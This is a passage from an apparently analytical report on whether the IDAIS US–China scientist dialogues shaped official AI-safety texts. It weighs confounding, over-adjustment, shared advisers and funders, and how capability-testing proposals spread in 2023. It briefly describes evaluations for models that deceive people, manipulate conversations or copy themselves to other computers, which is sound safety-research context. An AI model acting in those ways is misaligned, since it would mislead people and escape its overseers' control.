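The bottom row of the table could be the same even if the dialogue had a large effect. This would happen if prominence had no bearing on either text and the statement persuaded officials to adopt 54% of its ideas, when they would otherwise have adopted 19%. Cancelling the dialogue would then remove about 32 of the 70 adopted ideas. Someone with only the two texts could not tell this case from the one in which the dialogue has no effect.

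Information about prominence would separate the two cases, but it has to be accurate. Suppose a researcher in the no-effect case judges prominence by counting papers and misclassifies one idea in five. Among the ideas she labels prominent, officials adopt 58% of those in the statement and 34% of the rest. Among the ideas she labels obscure, the figures are 43% and 13%. Gaps of about 25 and 31 points remain after she has tried to remove the effect of prominence, and she might easily mistake them for the dialogue's influence.

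If a second common cause, such as an alarming accident, also put certain ideas into both texts, the texts would remain associated even if she measured prominence perfectly.

### When adjusting hides a real effect

In the invented example, experts' opinions come before the dialogue. But a dialogue can also change what experts think, and their changed opinions may then reach officials:

dialogue statement → later expert opinion → official text

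Here, too, the association between the statement and the official text disappears once expert opinion is held fixed. It also disappears in the reverse chain and when opinion is a common cause of both. Its disappearance therefore does not show that the dialogue had no effect, unless the researcher also knows which came first.

Controlling for how prominent ideas become after a dialogue can hide the dialogue's influence. Suppose the organisers choose the ideas in their statement at random, so that no common cause lies behind the choice. An idea in the statement has a 60% chance of becoming prominent afterwards, and any other idea has a 20% chance. Officials ignore the statement but adopt 60% of prominent ideas and 10% of the rest. An idea's chance of adoption is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% if it is in the statement and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% if it is not, so the dialogue doubles the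 chance. But a researcher who compared only ideas that ended up equally prominent would find no difference.

Epidemiologists call this mistake over-adjustment. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for a mediator closes one of the paths by which a cause works. If it was the only path, the estimated effect is exactly zero. Adjusting for a consequence of the mediator closes part of the path. In a study of dialogues, that consequence might be the number of newspaper articles about an idea after the meeting.

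Over-adjustment can exaggerate or reverse an effect, though researchers often assume it only makes effects look smaller. Smit and colleagues simulated data on education and breast cancer in which education raised women's risk in some ways and lowered it by making them less likely to smoke. Overall, more educated women had a risk 2 percentage points higher. Adjusting for smoking removed the protective path, and the difference rose to 13 points. Something similar could happen with a dialogue that made an idea more prominent but also made some politicians suspicious of it because foreign scientists had endorsed it. A researcher who adjusted for later prominence would measure only the effect of the suspicion, and might conclude that the dialogue had done harm when on balance it had helped.

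Measuring expert opinion beforehand addresses this problem for a single meeting but is harder to apply to a series such as IDAIS. Expert opinion in early July 2025 may have been a common cause of the statement from that month's Shanghai meeting and of later policies. It may also have been partly an effect of the three earlier meetings, so researchers should adjust for it when studying the Shanghai meeting alone but not when studying the whole series.

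Researchers cannot measure the influence of the expert community and of the dialogue in one step. If the community affects both the dialogue and the official text, and the dialogue also affects the text, then the community confounds the dialogue's effect, while the dialogue mediates the community's. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, describes the general form of this problem. Researchers need to adjust for the community's views to estimate the dialogue's effect, but they should not adjust for the dialogue when estimating the community's total effect, because the dialogue is one of the ways the community influences the text.

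### When several channels would each have been enough

Lawyers in Britain and America use the "but-for" test, which is close to the standard for direct influence, to ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts depart from the test when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have destroyed it, each person could argue that the house would have burned down without their fire, but courts hold both liable. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*.

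Official texts may be overdetermined too. A minister might decide to require incident reporting if any one of three bodies recommends it: a dialogue, her advisory committee or the national academy of sciences. If all three recommend it and she takes all three into account, she would still have required reporting had any one of them not done so. Under the but-for test, none of the three made a difference, although together they are the reason the rule exists.

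Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by treating causation as a matter of degree. Someone who votes for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 victory. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each winning voter a degree of responsibility of 1 at 6–5, because every vote for the winner is decisive. At 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive, so the degree is 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. At 1001–0 it is 1/501.

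By the same calculation, the dialogue's degree of responsibility for the minister's rule is 1/3, because two other recommendations would have to be absent before the dialogue's became decisive. If she acted only when at least two bodies agreed, the degree would be 1/2. These figures are not shares of the credit, since the eleven voters' degrees add up to almost 2.

The answer changes if the minister had made up her mind in March, on the committee's advice, and the dialogue statement came out in May. The committee then *pre-empted* the dialogue, and the dialogue's degree of responsibility is zero. Courts similarly do not hold a defendant liable for a harm that another sufficient cause brought about first. From outside, a pre-empted dialogue can look the same as one that helped to overdetermine the decision, because in both cases the statement contains the same proposal as the rule and comes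 out before it. The cases differ in when the minister decided and what she had read by then.

A dialogue that was not needed for the rule may still have affected when it was adopted. A third recommendation might persuade the minister to act before the summer rather than after it, which would count as direct influence. Supporters may therefore concede too much when they say that a policy would have come "anyway".

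### Claiming a contribution instead

Supporters of dialogues can reply that one meeting is seldom decisive and that they claim only a contribution. Evaluators of aid programmes and other public projects face the same difficulty, and some have defined "contribution" precisely. Mayne (2012), in *Making causal claims*, defined a contributory cause as a necessary part of a package of factors that together were sufficient for the result. The programme need not be sufficient alone, and a different package without it could also have produced the result.

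The idea goes back to Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965), which argued that what people call a cause is often not a necessary and sufficient condition. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that the legal scholar Richard Wright put forward a similar definition in 1985, in which a cause is a "necessary element in a sufficient set". A dialogue, a receptive minister and a recent accident might form such a set. If the minister and the accident would not have been enough on their own, the dialogue contributed, even if a different government would have acted after an election.

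This claim is weaker than a claim of direct influence, but it can still be false when there is a common cause. In the example with 200 ideas, an idea's prominence and the officials' habit of listening to experts are enough to explain the official text, and adding the dialogue's statement to the package makes no difference.

Mayne avoided counterfactual comparisons because he thought nobody could separate a complex programme from its surroundings. But calling the dialogue a necessary part of a package implies the counterfactual that the rest of the package would not have been enough without the dialogue.

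Mayne also set out what evaluators need to show. In ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a brief he wrote in 2008 for an initiative in agricultural research, he asked for four kinds of evidence:

1. a reasoned account of how the programme should produce the result;
2. evidence that the programme carried out its activities;
3. evidence that the expected steps happened, one after another;
4. an assessment of other influences, which either rules them out as significant or recognises how much they contributed.

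IDAIS does well on the first two. Officials plausibly take notice when prominent scientists from rival countries agree, and the scientists did meet and publish statements. Public evidence of the expected steps ends with the presentations to officials, and those who credit IDAIS with influence rarely assess other influences on the policy.

Mayne separated results that a programme controls from those it influences directly, through contact with people, and those it influences only indirectly. Organisers control whether a dialogue takes place and produces a statement, and they can directly influence the people in the room. They can influence most official texts only indirectly, and other factors matter more there. A claim that a dialogue changed its participants' minds is therefore easier to support than a claim that it changed a law. Mayne also advised evaluators to ask at the start whether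 the programme could plausibly have made an important contribution, given its size and everything else that was going on, which is a reasonable question to ask about a meeting of three or four days.

Standards for claims of influence remain loose. In *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, Nielsen and Lemire (2026) reviewed 53 publications on Mayne's contribution analysis and concluded that the field still needed quality standards. They note that by 2011 Mayne had added a requirement to disprove alternative explanations, and they cite another evaluator's suggestion that some studies use the approach in name only. The evaluator Michael Patton worried that contribution was a criterion "so weak that a finding of no contribution is extremely unlikely".

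Supporters can answer Patton's worry by making claims specific enough to be proved wrong. "The ministry took its threshold for reporting incidents from the dialogue statement" is much easier to check than "The dialogue contributed to the framework", which is very hard to refute. A ministry draft that had the same threshold before the statement was written would refute the specific claim, as would evidence that the drafters took the figure from their own advisers. If no such evidence turned up, supporters would still have to explain why the ministry would not have found a similar threshold elsewhere.

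## How far do dialogue participants and official advisers share colleagues and funders?

A common cause can explain matching texts only if something connects the people behind them. The experts who sign dialogue statements may also advise governments, and the same funders may pay for both activities. Several groups of government advisers publish their members' names, and the main funders publish their grants, so outsiders can check both connections.

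### People who appear in both groups

According to IDAIS's published lists, 58 people signed at least one statement from its first four meetings. Two series of expert reports show whom governments consult on AI safety.

The *International AI Safety Report* sums up research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Governments agreed to support it at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. The first full edition was Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the second was *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

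The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for technical research on AI safety. It has two editions, Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues' *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and Singapore's government organised the meetings that led to both.

Neither series is an official text like a law or a declaration. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends no specific policies, and contributors to the Singapore Consensus speak for themselves. The lists of contributors show whom governments ask for advice, not who drafts their policies.

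| Document | Contributors | IDAIS signatories among them | Their roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | 96 | 9 (9%) | The chair, 6 of 32 senior advisers, 1 of 33 panel members, 1 writer |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | about 90 | 7 (8%) | The chair, 4 of 24 senior advisers, 1 panel member, 1 writer |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | about 110 | 21 (19%) | 6 of 8 planning committee members, 15 others |
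| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | about 115 | 17 (15%) | 8 of 14 steering committee members, 9 others |

Many of these names are common, so the match also depends on people's professional positions, which agree in nearly every case. One exception is Hongjiang Zhang, whom IDAIS lists as founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI and the 2025 Singapore Consensus lists as chairman of the company WIZ.AI. Another is Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired a European standards committee when he signed in Venice and is listed with the company Resaro in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. If these were different people, the two Singapore counts would each fall by one.

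The overlap is much larger as a share of IDAIS signatories. Half of the 58 signatories (29) contributed to at least one of the four documents, whereas about one in eleven contributors to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* had signed an IDAIS statement. Of the four scientists who convened the first IDAIS meeting, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang contributed to all four documents, and Andrew Yao contributed to three.

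The totals understate how much a contributor's role matters. Bengio's presence counts for more than one name in 96, because he has ultimate responsibility for the *International AI Safety Report* and oversaw it from beginning to end, while senior advisers only comment on drafts. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos is the only signatory among the writers of either edition. Benjamin Prud'homme, who works on the report's secretariat at Mila, signed in Venice and Shanghai, but the 96 do not include the secretariat.

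Governments nominated the members of the report's expert panel. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom China nominated, was the only one of the 33 nominees in 2025 who had signed an IDAIS statement. The overlap is much greater among the senior advisers, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yao. Anyone assembling eminent AI scientists would probably invite both of them and Bengio, so part of the overlap reflects fame. Fame could get a scientist invited to both a dialogue and an official panel even if neither influenced the other.

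Four of the 21 IDAIS signatories who contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus first signed an IDAIS statement in Shanghai that July, three months after the Singapore meeting. They were Brian Tse of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. If these four carried ideas between the two meetings, they more likely took them from Singapore to Shanghai than the other way round.

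Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng contributed to both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* and both editions of the Singapore Consensus, but none of them signed a statement from the first four IDAIS meetings. Mindermann was scientific lead of the 2025 report and, with Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. If those documents resemble each other, their shared contributors are a simpler explanation than influence from IDAIS.

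A count of signatures also misses close colleagues. Ng works at Concordia AI, which Tse founded. Scott Singer, who helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, works at the Carnegie Endowment. Its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed in Venice and informally reviewed the same report. Singer also co-wrote a study that traced the origins of China's AI safety association and gave no dialogue a leading part. The study is therefore less independent of the dialogues than it may look, although a personal connection would, if anything, have encouraged its authors to give IDAIS more credit.

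### Shared background at a research centre

Several links between IDAIS and the *International AI Safety Report* run through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that works on AI policy. Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, was a research scholar at GovAI, according to SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a biography from the Singapore conference. His colleague Isabella Duan, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, was an intern there, according to *Isabella Duan*, a profile on FAR.AI's website. Robert Trager, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is GovAI's international governance lead, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*. He also co-directs the initiative, which co-hosted the London meeting, and regularly advises governments and companies.

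On the official side, GovAI's *Ben Clifford* describes Clifford as project manager of the report's interim edition, which governments received at the Seoul summit in May 2024. He also worked with the British government on the AI Safety Summit and the AI Safety Institute. The 2026 edition lists Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, as independent, but GovAI's *Stephen Clare* describes him as overseeing the centre's research processes and programmes. Sam Manning of GovAI helped write both editions. The 2025 secretariat also included a Claire Dennis, and Oxford Martin School's *Claire Dennis* describes a GovAI research scholar and former American diplomat of the same name.

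These biographies are fairly thin evidence of a shared background. Most give no dates for their subjects' time at GovAI, so they do not show that Heide and Clifford, for example, were there at the same time or ever discussed a dialogue.

Such chains are also easy to find through any large institution. Edward Felten of Princeton signed the first IDAIS statement and was a senior adviser to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. He founded the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, which Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, now directs. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* adds that Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, was a doctoral student at the centre, and that Jonathan Barry, a project manager, took a master's degree at Princeton. These links do not show that Princeton's researchers share the views of the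 IDAIS signatories.

The links through GovAI are more informative because the centre specialises in AI governance. People who have worked there have probably come across many of the same policy proposals, including some that later appeared in IDAIS statements, though they may have disagreed about them.

### Who pays for the dialogues

IDAIS has at least three philanthropic backers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum for its work on AI policy, according to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped create Skype, gave $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. The Packard Foundation provided $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These grants total about $2.1 million.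 IDAIS states that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from companies that develop AI.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, have supported the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Berggruen also co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, where its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the statement. The two best-known US–China dialogues on AI therefore share a backer, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

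The funders of IDAIS also support organisations that advise governments. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave GovAI a single grant of $2.5 million, which exceeded all the grants to the Safe AI Forum and IDAIS listed above. It has also supported the RAND Corporation, a large American policy institute, and given $300,000 to an initiative on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Another grant, of $35,000, paid for research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

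Tallinn's giving overlaps with this. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the following sums, among others, for organisations that work on AI policy:

| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | American policy organisation |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | Open Philanthropy also funds RAND |
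| FAR.AI | $919,000 | Ran the first IDAIS meeting |
| GovAI | $756,000 | Former or current staff on both sides |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $572,000 | A researcher there contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | Co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in London |

Some of this money depended on other donors. All but $60,000 of GovAI's sum, for example, was a pledge to match outside donations.

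In 2024 Tallinn also gave $4 million to Mila for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity, and $300,000 to the Center for AI Safety for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that controls technology exports. Tallinn and the Packard Foundation have also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of more than $10 million whose other backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

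Funding from Open Philanthropy or Tallinn could therefore be a common cause, influencing IDAIS as well as GovAI, Mila or RAND. But a grant to an institution need not pay for any particular person's work. These records don't show that philanthropic money funded Clifford's or Clare's work on the *International AI Safety Report*, or that Tallinn's gift to Mila supported the report's secretariat. Bengio credits the British government with providing the operational support and agreeing that the scientists should be fully independent.

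### How concentrated the money is

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provides most of the philanthropic funding for AI safety. Rough estimates put its grants in this area at $400 million in 2025, more than 70% of the roughly $550 million given by the field's main philanthropic funders. For 2026 the estimates are about $1 billion out of $1.8 billion, or around 56%. Its share has fallen mostly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation are giving much more. These totals count some money twice, since large funders also give to smaller ones, and they leave out what companies and governments spend themselves.

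Tallinn is a much smaller funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the 89 recipients from their websites and found that 86% of the money went to AI.

A funder that supports most of a field is well placed to affect what many of the field's experts work on, and so to act as a common cause. But its grants are then poor evidence that it did so in any one case. If Coefficient Giving funded 70% of the field's organisations, choosing each independently, any two would both have its funding about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). It would also fund many experts whose proposals never reached an official text. A funder present in nearly every case cannot explain why governments adopted one proposal and ignored another.

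### The dispute over Horizon fellows

The best-known argument about such funding concerns people inside government. In October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical expertise in such jobs. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative long-term risks and away from rules on harms that AI was already causing. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation.

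Politico's findings established that the funder had a route into American policymaking. They do not show whether the fellows changed any law, since an office that wants help with AI may take on a fellow because it already cares about the subject. Horizon's independence does not rule out influence by the funder, because a funder can choose an organisation whose judgement it trusts and then leave it alone.

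The fellowships offer a route to officials that does not pass through any dialogue. Even if dialogue participants and congressional analysts work largely apart, as Yaqi Li argues, they could still share funders. A funder might support a scientist at IDAIS and a Senate fellow who have never met, and both might recommend the same measure.

Later events are evidence against the simple claim that such money controls policy. A few weeks after the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* came out, Vice President J.D. Vance gave a speech at the AI summit in Paris that, according to Princeton University, signalled a shift in American policy from safety towards opportunity. Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department was on the report's expert panel in 2025, but the United States is not among the governments and bodies named as nominating members in 2026. The report's chair, senior scientists and funders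 hardly changed in the meantime, so American policy shifted even though the possible common causes remained in place.

### Do funders persuade people or select them?

A funder can make the same idea appear in two texts by persuading people or by selecting them. If it persuades them, recipients adopt an opinion they would not otherwise have held, perhaps because they talk to its staff or hope to renew their grants. If it selects them, it pays people who already hold that opinion to spend more time on it.

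The selection of advisers can affect policy as much as persuasion can, though people often treat it as the innocent explanation. Suppose 20 out of 100 experts favour red lines for AI. One in ten of both the supporters and the others has time to advise officials, so officials hear from two supporters and eight others. A funder then pays ten more supporters to move into policy work, so officials hear from twelve supporters and eight others. The proportion of advisers who favour red lines has risen from 20% to 60% without anyone changing their mind.

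The evidence on IDAIS fits selection better. Tallinn made his recorded grant in 2024 and the Packard Foundation made its grants in 2025 and 2026, so none of this money can have shaped the first IDAIS statement, from October 2023. Tallinn's grant came from a committee of the Survival and Flourishing Fund that does not consider applications, but approaches people who seem able to advance its list of priorities. The most prominent signatories do not depend on this money for their careers. Hinton, for example, is an emeritus professor with a Nobel Prize.

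Experts also help to direct the money. In 2025 the fund asked twelve evaluators to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant organisation, then combined their answers with Tallinn's judgement of whom to trust. One of the evaluators was Ó hÉigeartaigh, who contributed to the Singapore Consensus that April and signed the IDAIS statement in July. To the extent that evaluators like him decide who gets grants, the community and the funder influence each other.

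This need not mean that insiders reward their friends. The fund's main track, where Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of six evaluators, recommended nothing for GovAI or the Oxford Martin initiative. Most of the money for those two came from a separate group of evaluators concerned with fairness and from an average of all the evaluators' estimates. The fund also supports organisations with quite different politics and research interests, including a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell.

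Persuasion is harder to rule out, because it can happen without leaving a record. A researcher may drop a project she thinks no funder will like, and nobody else will know she considered it. Funders can also argue for their ideas in person. Tallinn was one of about 115 contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, listed under the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, sat on the steering committee.

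To tell whether grants changed recipients' views or went to people who already agreed with the funders, researchers would need to know what recipients thought before they received a grant, and whether similar experts without one changed their views in the same way. The grant records show only who paid, how much and usually for what.

### Advisers without a visible tie

Any explanation based on these connections also has to account for the people who lack them. Of the 96 contributors to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, 87 had not signed any IDAIS statement. These 87 included the economist Daron Acemoglu, civil servants from several ministries and a director at the OECD. Some may be connected to the same funders through their employers, but many work for governments or universities whose main income comes from elsewhere. The 2025 report states that its contributors still disagreed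 on several questions, minor and major.

Even a few people who belong to both groups can matter a great deal if they write the texts. But this explains a match only if at least one of them put the same idea into both texts, or persuaded those who did. Shared membership makes this possible but does not show that it happened. Useful evidence would be a draft of the *International AI Safety Report* or of a ministry's framework in which an idea first appears in a passage that one of these people wrote, or after one of them commented.

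### The Chinese state needs separate evidence

Most of the connections traced so far involve Western institutions. None of the grants described here went to a Chinese ministry, and money for GovAI or RAND seems unlikely to have led Chinese officials to write a particular clause. If a common cause produced both an IDAIS statement and a Chinese official text, it more likely worked through Chinese experts with posts close to the state.

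Several Chinese participants in the dialogues have or had official ties. China nominated Zeng to the panel of the *International AI Safety Report* for both editions, and he signed the first three IDAIS statements. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The signatories in Shanghai also included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Hu and a CAICT colleague, Liu Bo, later contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

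Such access does not guarantee that Chinese leaders take the experts' advice. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that the China AI Safety and Development Association brings together leading experts but faces obstacles to becoming as influential as it hopes. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers think the government backs the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. They add that Chinese leaders have signalled concern about AI safety but that their immediate priority is innovation and economic growth. A Chinese official text that echoes an IDAIS statement might therefore result more from diplomacy than from the scientists' arguments or a shared body of experts.

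The CAICT signatories are the most ambiguous case. Ideas could have passed through them in either direction between the ministry and the Shanghai meeting, or the meeting may have made no difference to their advice. Drafts from CAICT or the ministry dated before and after July 2025 could help show which happened.

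## How does shared reading put the same proposals into both kinds of text?

Two experts who have never met can still give the same advice if they have read the same papers. Three texts from autumn 2023 are close enough in date and subject to check whether this happened. On 31 October, the IDAIS conveners released their first statement. The same day, a researcher who had helped set up their meeting published, with two colleagues, a guide for organisers of similar dialogues. A day later, governments at Bletchley Park agreed their declaration. All three texts contain some version of the idea, developed in two research papers earlier that year, that somebody should test AI models for dangerous abilities.

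### The organisers' guide and its sources

Guest, Aird and Heide's *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) offers advice to people who organise, fund or chair unofficial meetings on AI safety. The advice is meant for meetings where technical experts from at least the United States and China discuss catastrophic risks, which is also a fair description of IDAIS. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* credits Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk with helping to develop the first IDAIS meeting, and Heide was the press contact for the meeting's statement.

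Guest and colleagues sketched an "overarching plan" for participants to discuss. It has three parts:

1. Companies would need a national licence before training a highly capable new model.
2. To get the licence, they would commit to safety evaluations, and they would not deploy a model that failed.
3. Governments would track large clusters of AI chips, so that regulators could notice a company that had many chips but no licence.

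In a footnote, they acknowledged that the plan resembled proposals in two papers by many leading figures in AI governance and safety.

The earlier paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and 19 colleagues, May 2023), proposed two kinds of test. *Dangerous capability evaluations* measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by exploiting software flaws, deceiving people or copying itself to other computers. *Alignment evaluations* measure whether it tends to use such abilities harmfully. A capability test can be simple. In one that Google DeepMind was developing, the model has to steer a conversation so that an unsuspecting person says a particular word, which gives some idea of its skill at manipulation. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test before, during and after training, and to delay or pause training if the results were worrying.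 They also suggested that governments require external audits of highly capable models.

In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues (2023) made testing part of a wider scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted safety standards, ways to enforce them, and ways to give regulators "visibility" into AI development. They considered licences as one option for enforcement, but thought these might be too heavy a burden for the models of the time. Guest and colleagues put licences first in their plan, but warned organisers not to assume that any of the measures was desirable.

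These sources overlap a good deal. Seven people worked on both papers. On tracking chips, Guest and colleagues cited work by Shavit and Whittlestone, who had both contributed to the July paper. They also cited a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading AI companies should test for dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues, who included the survey's first author, Jonas Schuett, had used the same figure. Much of the advice came from one fairly small group of people, so a reader who found the same recommendation in the guide, the survey and the two papers might wrongly count four independent sources.

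### One proposal in seven texts

British officials took up testing before the summit. On 27 October they published the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of safety practices for companies to consider, which they did not present as government policy. On 2 November, a smaller group of governments and ten companies backed a statement on testing in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). With the two papers, the guide, the IDAIS statement and the declaration, that makes seven texts:

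| Text | Date in 2023 | Who was behind it | What it contains on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | May | 21 researchers | Evaluations of "dangerous capabilities" and "alignment" |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July | 24 contributors | Assessments of "dangerous capabilities" and "controllability" |
| *Emerging processes* | 27 October | British officials, with outside advice | Evaluations for "dangerous capabilities", "lack of controllability", societal harms and system security |
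| Organisers' guide | 31 October | Guest, Aird and Heide | "Dangerous capability evaluations" and "alignment evaluations" |
| IDAIS statement | 31 October | 19 signatories | Independent audits of "model safety" |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | "Safety testing", evaluations and monitoring of "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| *Safety Testing* | 2 November | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Evaluations for "potentially harmful capabilities" before and after deployment |

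The British list of practices closely resembles the two papers. Anderljung and colleagues had asked which dangerous capabilities a model has and how controllable it is, and the officials' first two headings match those questions. The officials then described controllability problems as "propensities to apply their capabilities" in ways that neither users nor developers want, which is closer to Shevlane and colleagues' phrase, a model's "propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities". The officials seem to have combined the term from the July paper with the definition from the May paper. They also noted that some people call controllability "alignment". Like Shevlane and colleagues, they advised companies to test earlier or similar models before training a new one.

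The officials' other two headings probably reflect different advice. Societal harms include bias and discrimination, which Shevlane and colleagues mentioned only as something existing tests already measured. The officials had also consulted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

The IDAIS statement matches the papers' wording less closely. The full text, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release, does not contain the phrase "dangerous capabilities". The signatories wanted independent auditors to examine information security and model safety, and developers to predict how their systems would behave in outside evaluations. Developers would also have to satisfy regulators, during training and before deployment, that a system would not cross certain red lines. The closest match in wording is in a different proposal, the compulsory registration of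 advanced models. The signatories wanted registration to give governments "visibility into emerging risks", and the July paper's abstract includes "registration and reporting requirements to provide regulators with visibility".

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is much vaguer. The governments said developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to monitor "potentially harmful capabilities". British officials had used "dangerous", which also appears in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023). Diplomats may have chosen the milder "harmful" so that 28 countries could agree on the wording. But Shevlane and colleagues had used "harmful capabilities" too, so the change isn't evidence of a new source.

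The proposal became more definite on 2 November, when governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the most advanced models. Britain gave its new AI Safety Institute the first task of preparing to test the next generation of models. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since tested several models before their release.

### What the officials had read

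The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* cites neither paper in its section on model evaluation. Later in the document, it cites the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues for the point that some training data may make a model's dangerous capabilities worse, so somebody on the drafting team knew that paper. This documents a link between the literature behind the organisers' guide and an official text, but the citation concerns training data, and only the wording connects the paper with the passage on testing.

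The officials could also have got these ideas in conversation. They thanked several organisations for comments and suggestions, including GovAI, where Anderljung and Heide worked, and the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release.

The week before the summit, the UK Government also published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Five of its eight expert reviewers were connected to the two research papers. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano had co-written the one on evaluation, and William Isaac had commented on it. Sara Hooker had contributed to the one on regulation, and Irene Solaiman had commented on it. The reviewers only commented on the discussion paper, and the government said it did not represent their views. Officials also had other sources. They drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK Government's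 *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, and a minister told the UK Parliament that the government had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations before the summit.

Many leading AI companies had already committed in July 2023 to six of the practices on the British list, including model evaluation. Officials could have copied it from those commitments without reading either paper. But the commitments were not a separate source of ideas, because employees of several leading companies had helped write both papers.

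Calling the two papers the common cause would be too simple. Shevlane and colleagues thanked the participants of two events in February 2023, one a workshop on dangerous capability evaluations, and the tests of GPT-4 and Claude also came before their paper. If they had never published it, British officials would probably still have heard about capability testing from the people doing it. The same counterfactual question therefore applies to the papers as to the dialogues. The papers may have spread the idea and settled its vocabulary, or they may only have recorded what a group of researchers and companies already thought. Either way, the idea was circulating well before the scientists met at Ditchley Park in October.

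A training course could act as a common cause in much the same way, perhaps more strongly, because its teachers decide what everybody reads. If a future civil servant and a future dialogue organiser both studied the paper on evaluation in the same course, each might later propose capability tests. A syllabus alone would not show that this happened, since it lists the assigned reading but not who enrolled or did it. Researchers would need dated class lists, and would also have to check whether the syllabus included dialogue statements, in which case the course could be a mediator of a dialogue's influence.

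### The proposals that governments left out

Testing is only one of the measures in the IDAIS statement, and most of the others are missing from the declaration:

| Proposal | Organisers' guide | IDAIS statement | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking of large computing facilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tracking of AI incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licences for large training runs | Yes | No, but developers must satisfy regulators | No |
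| Compulsory registration of models | No | Yes | No |
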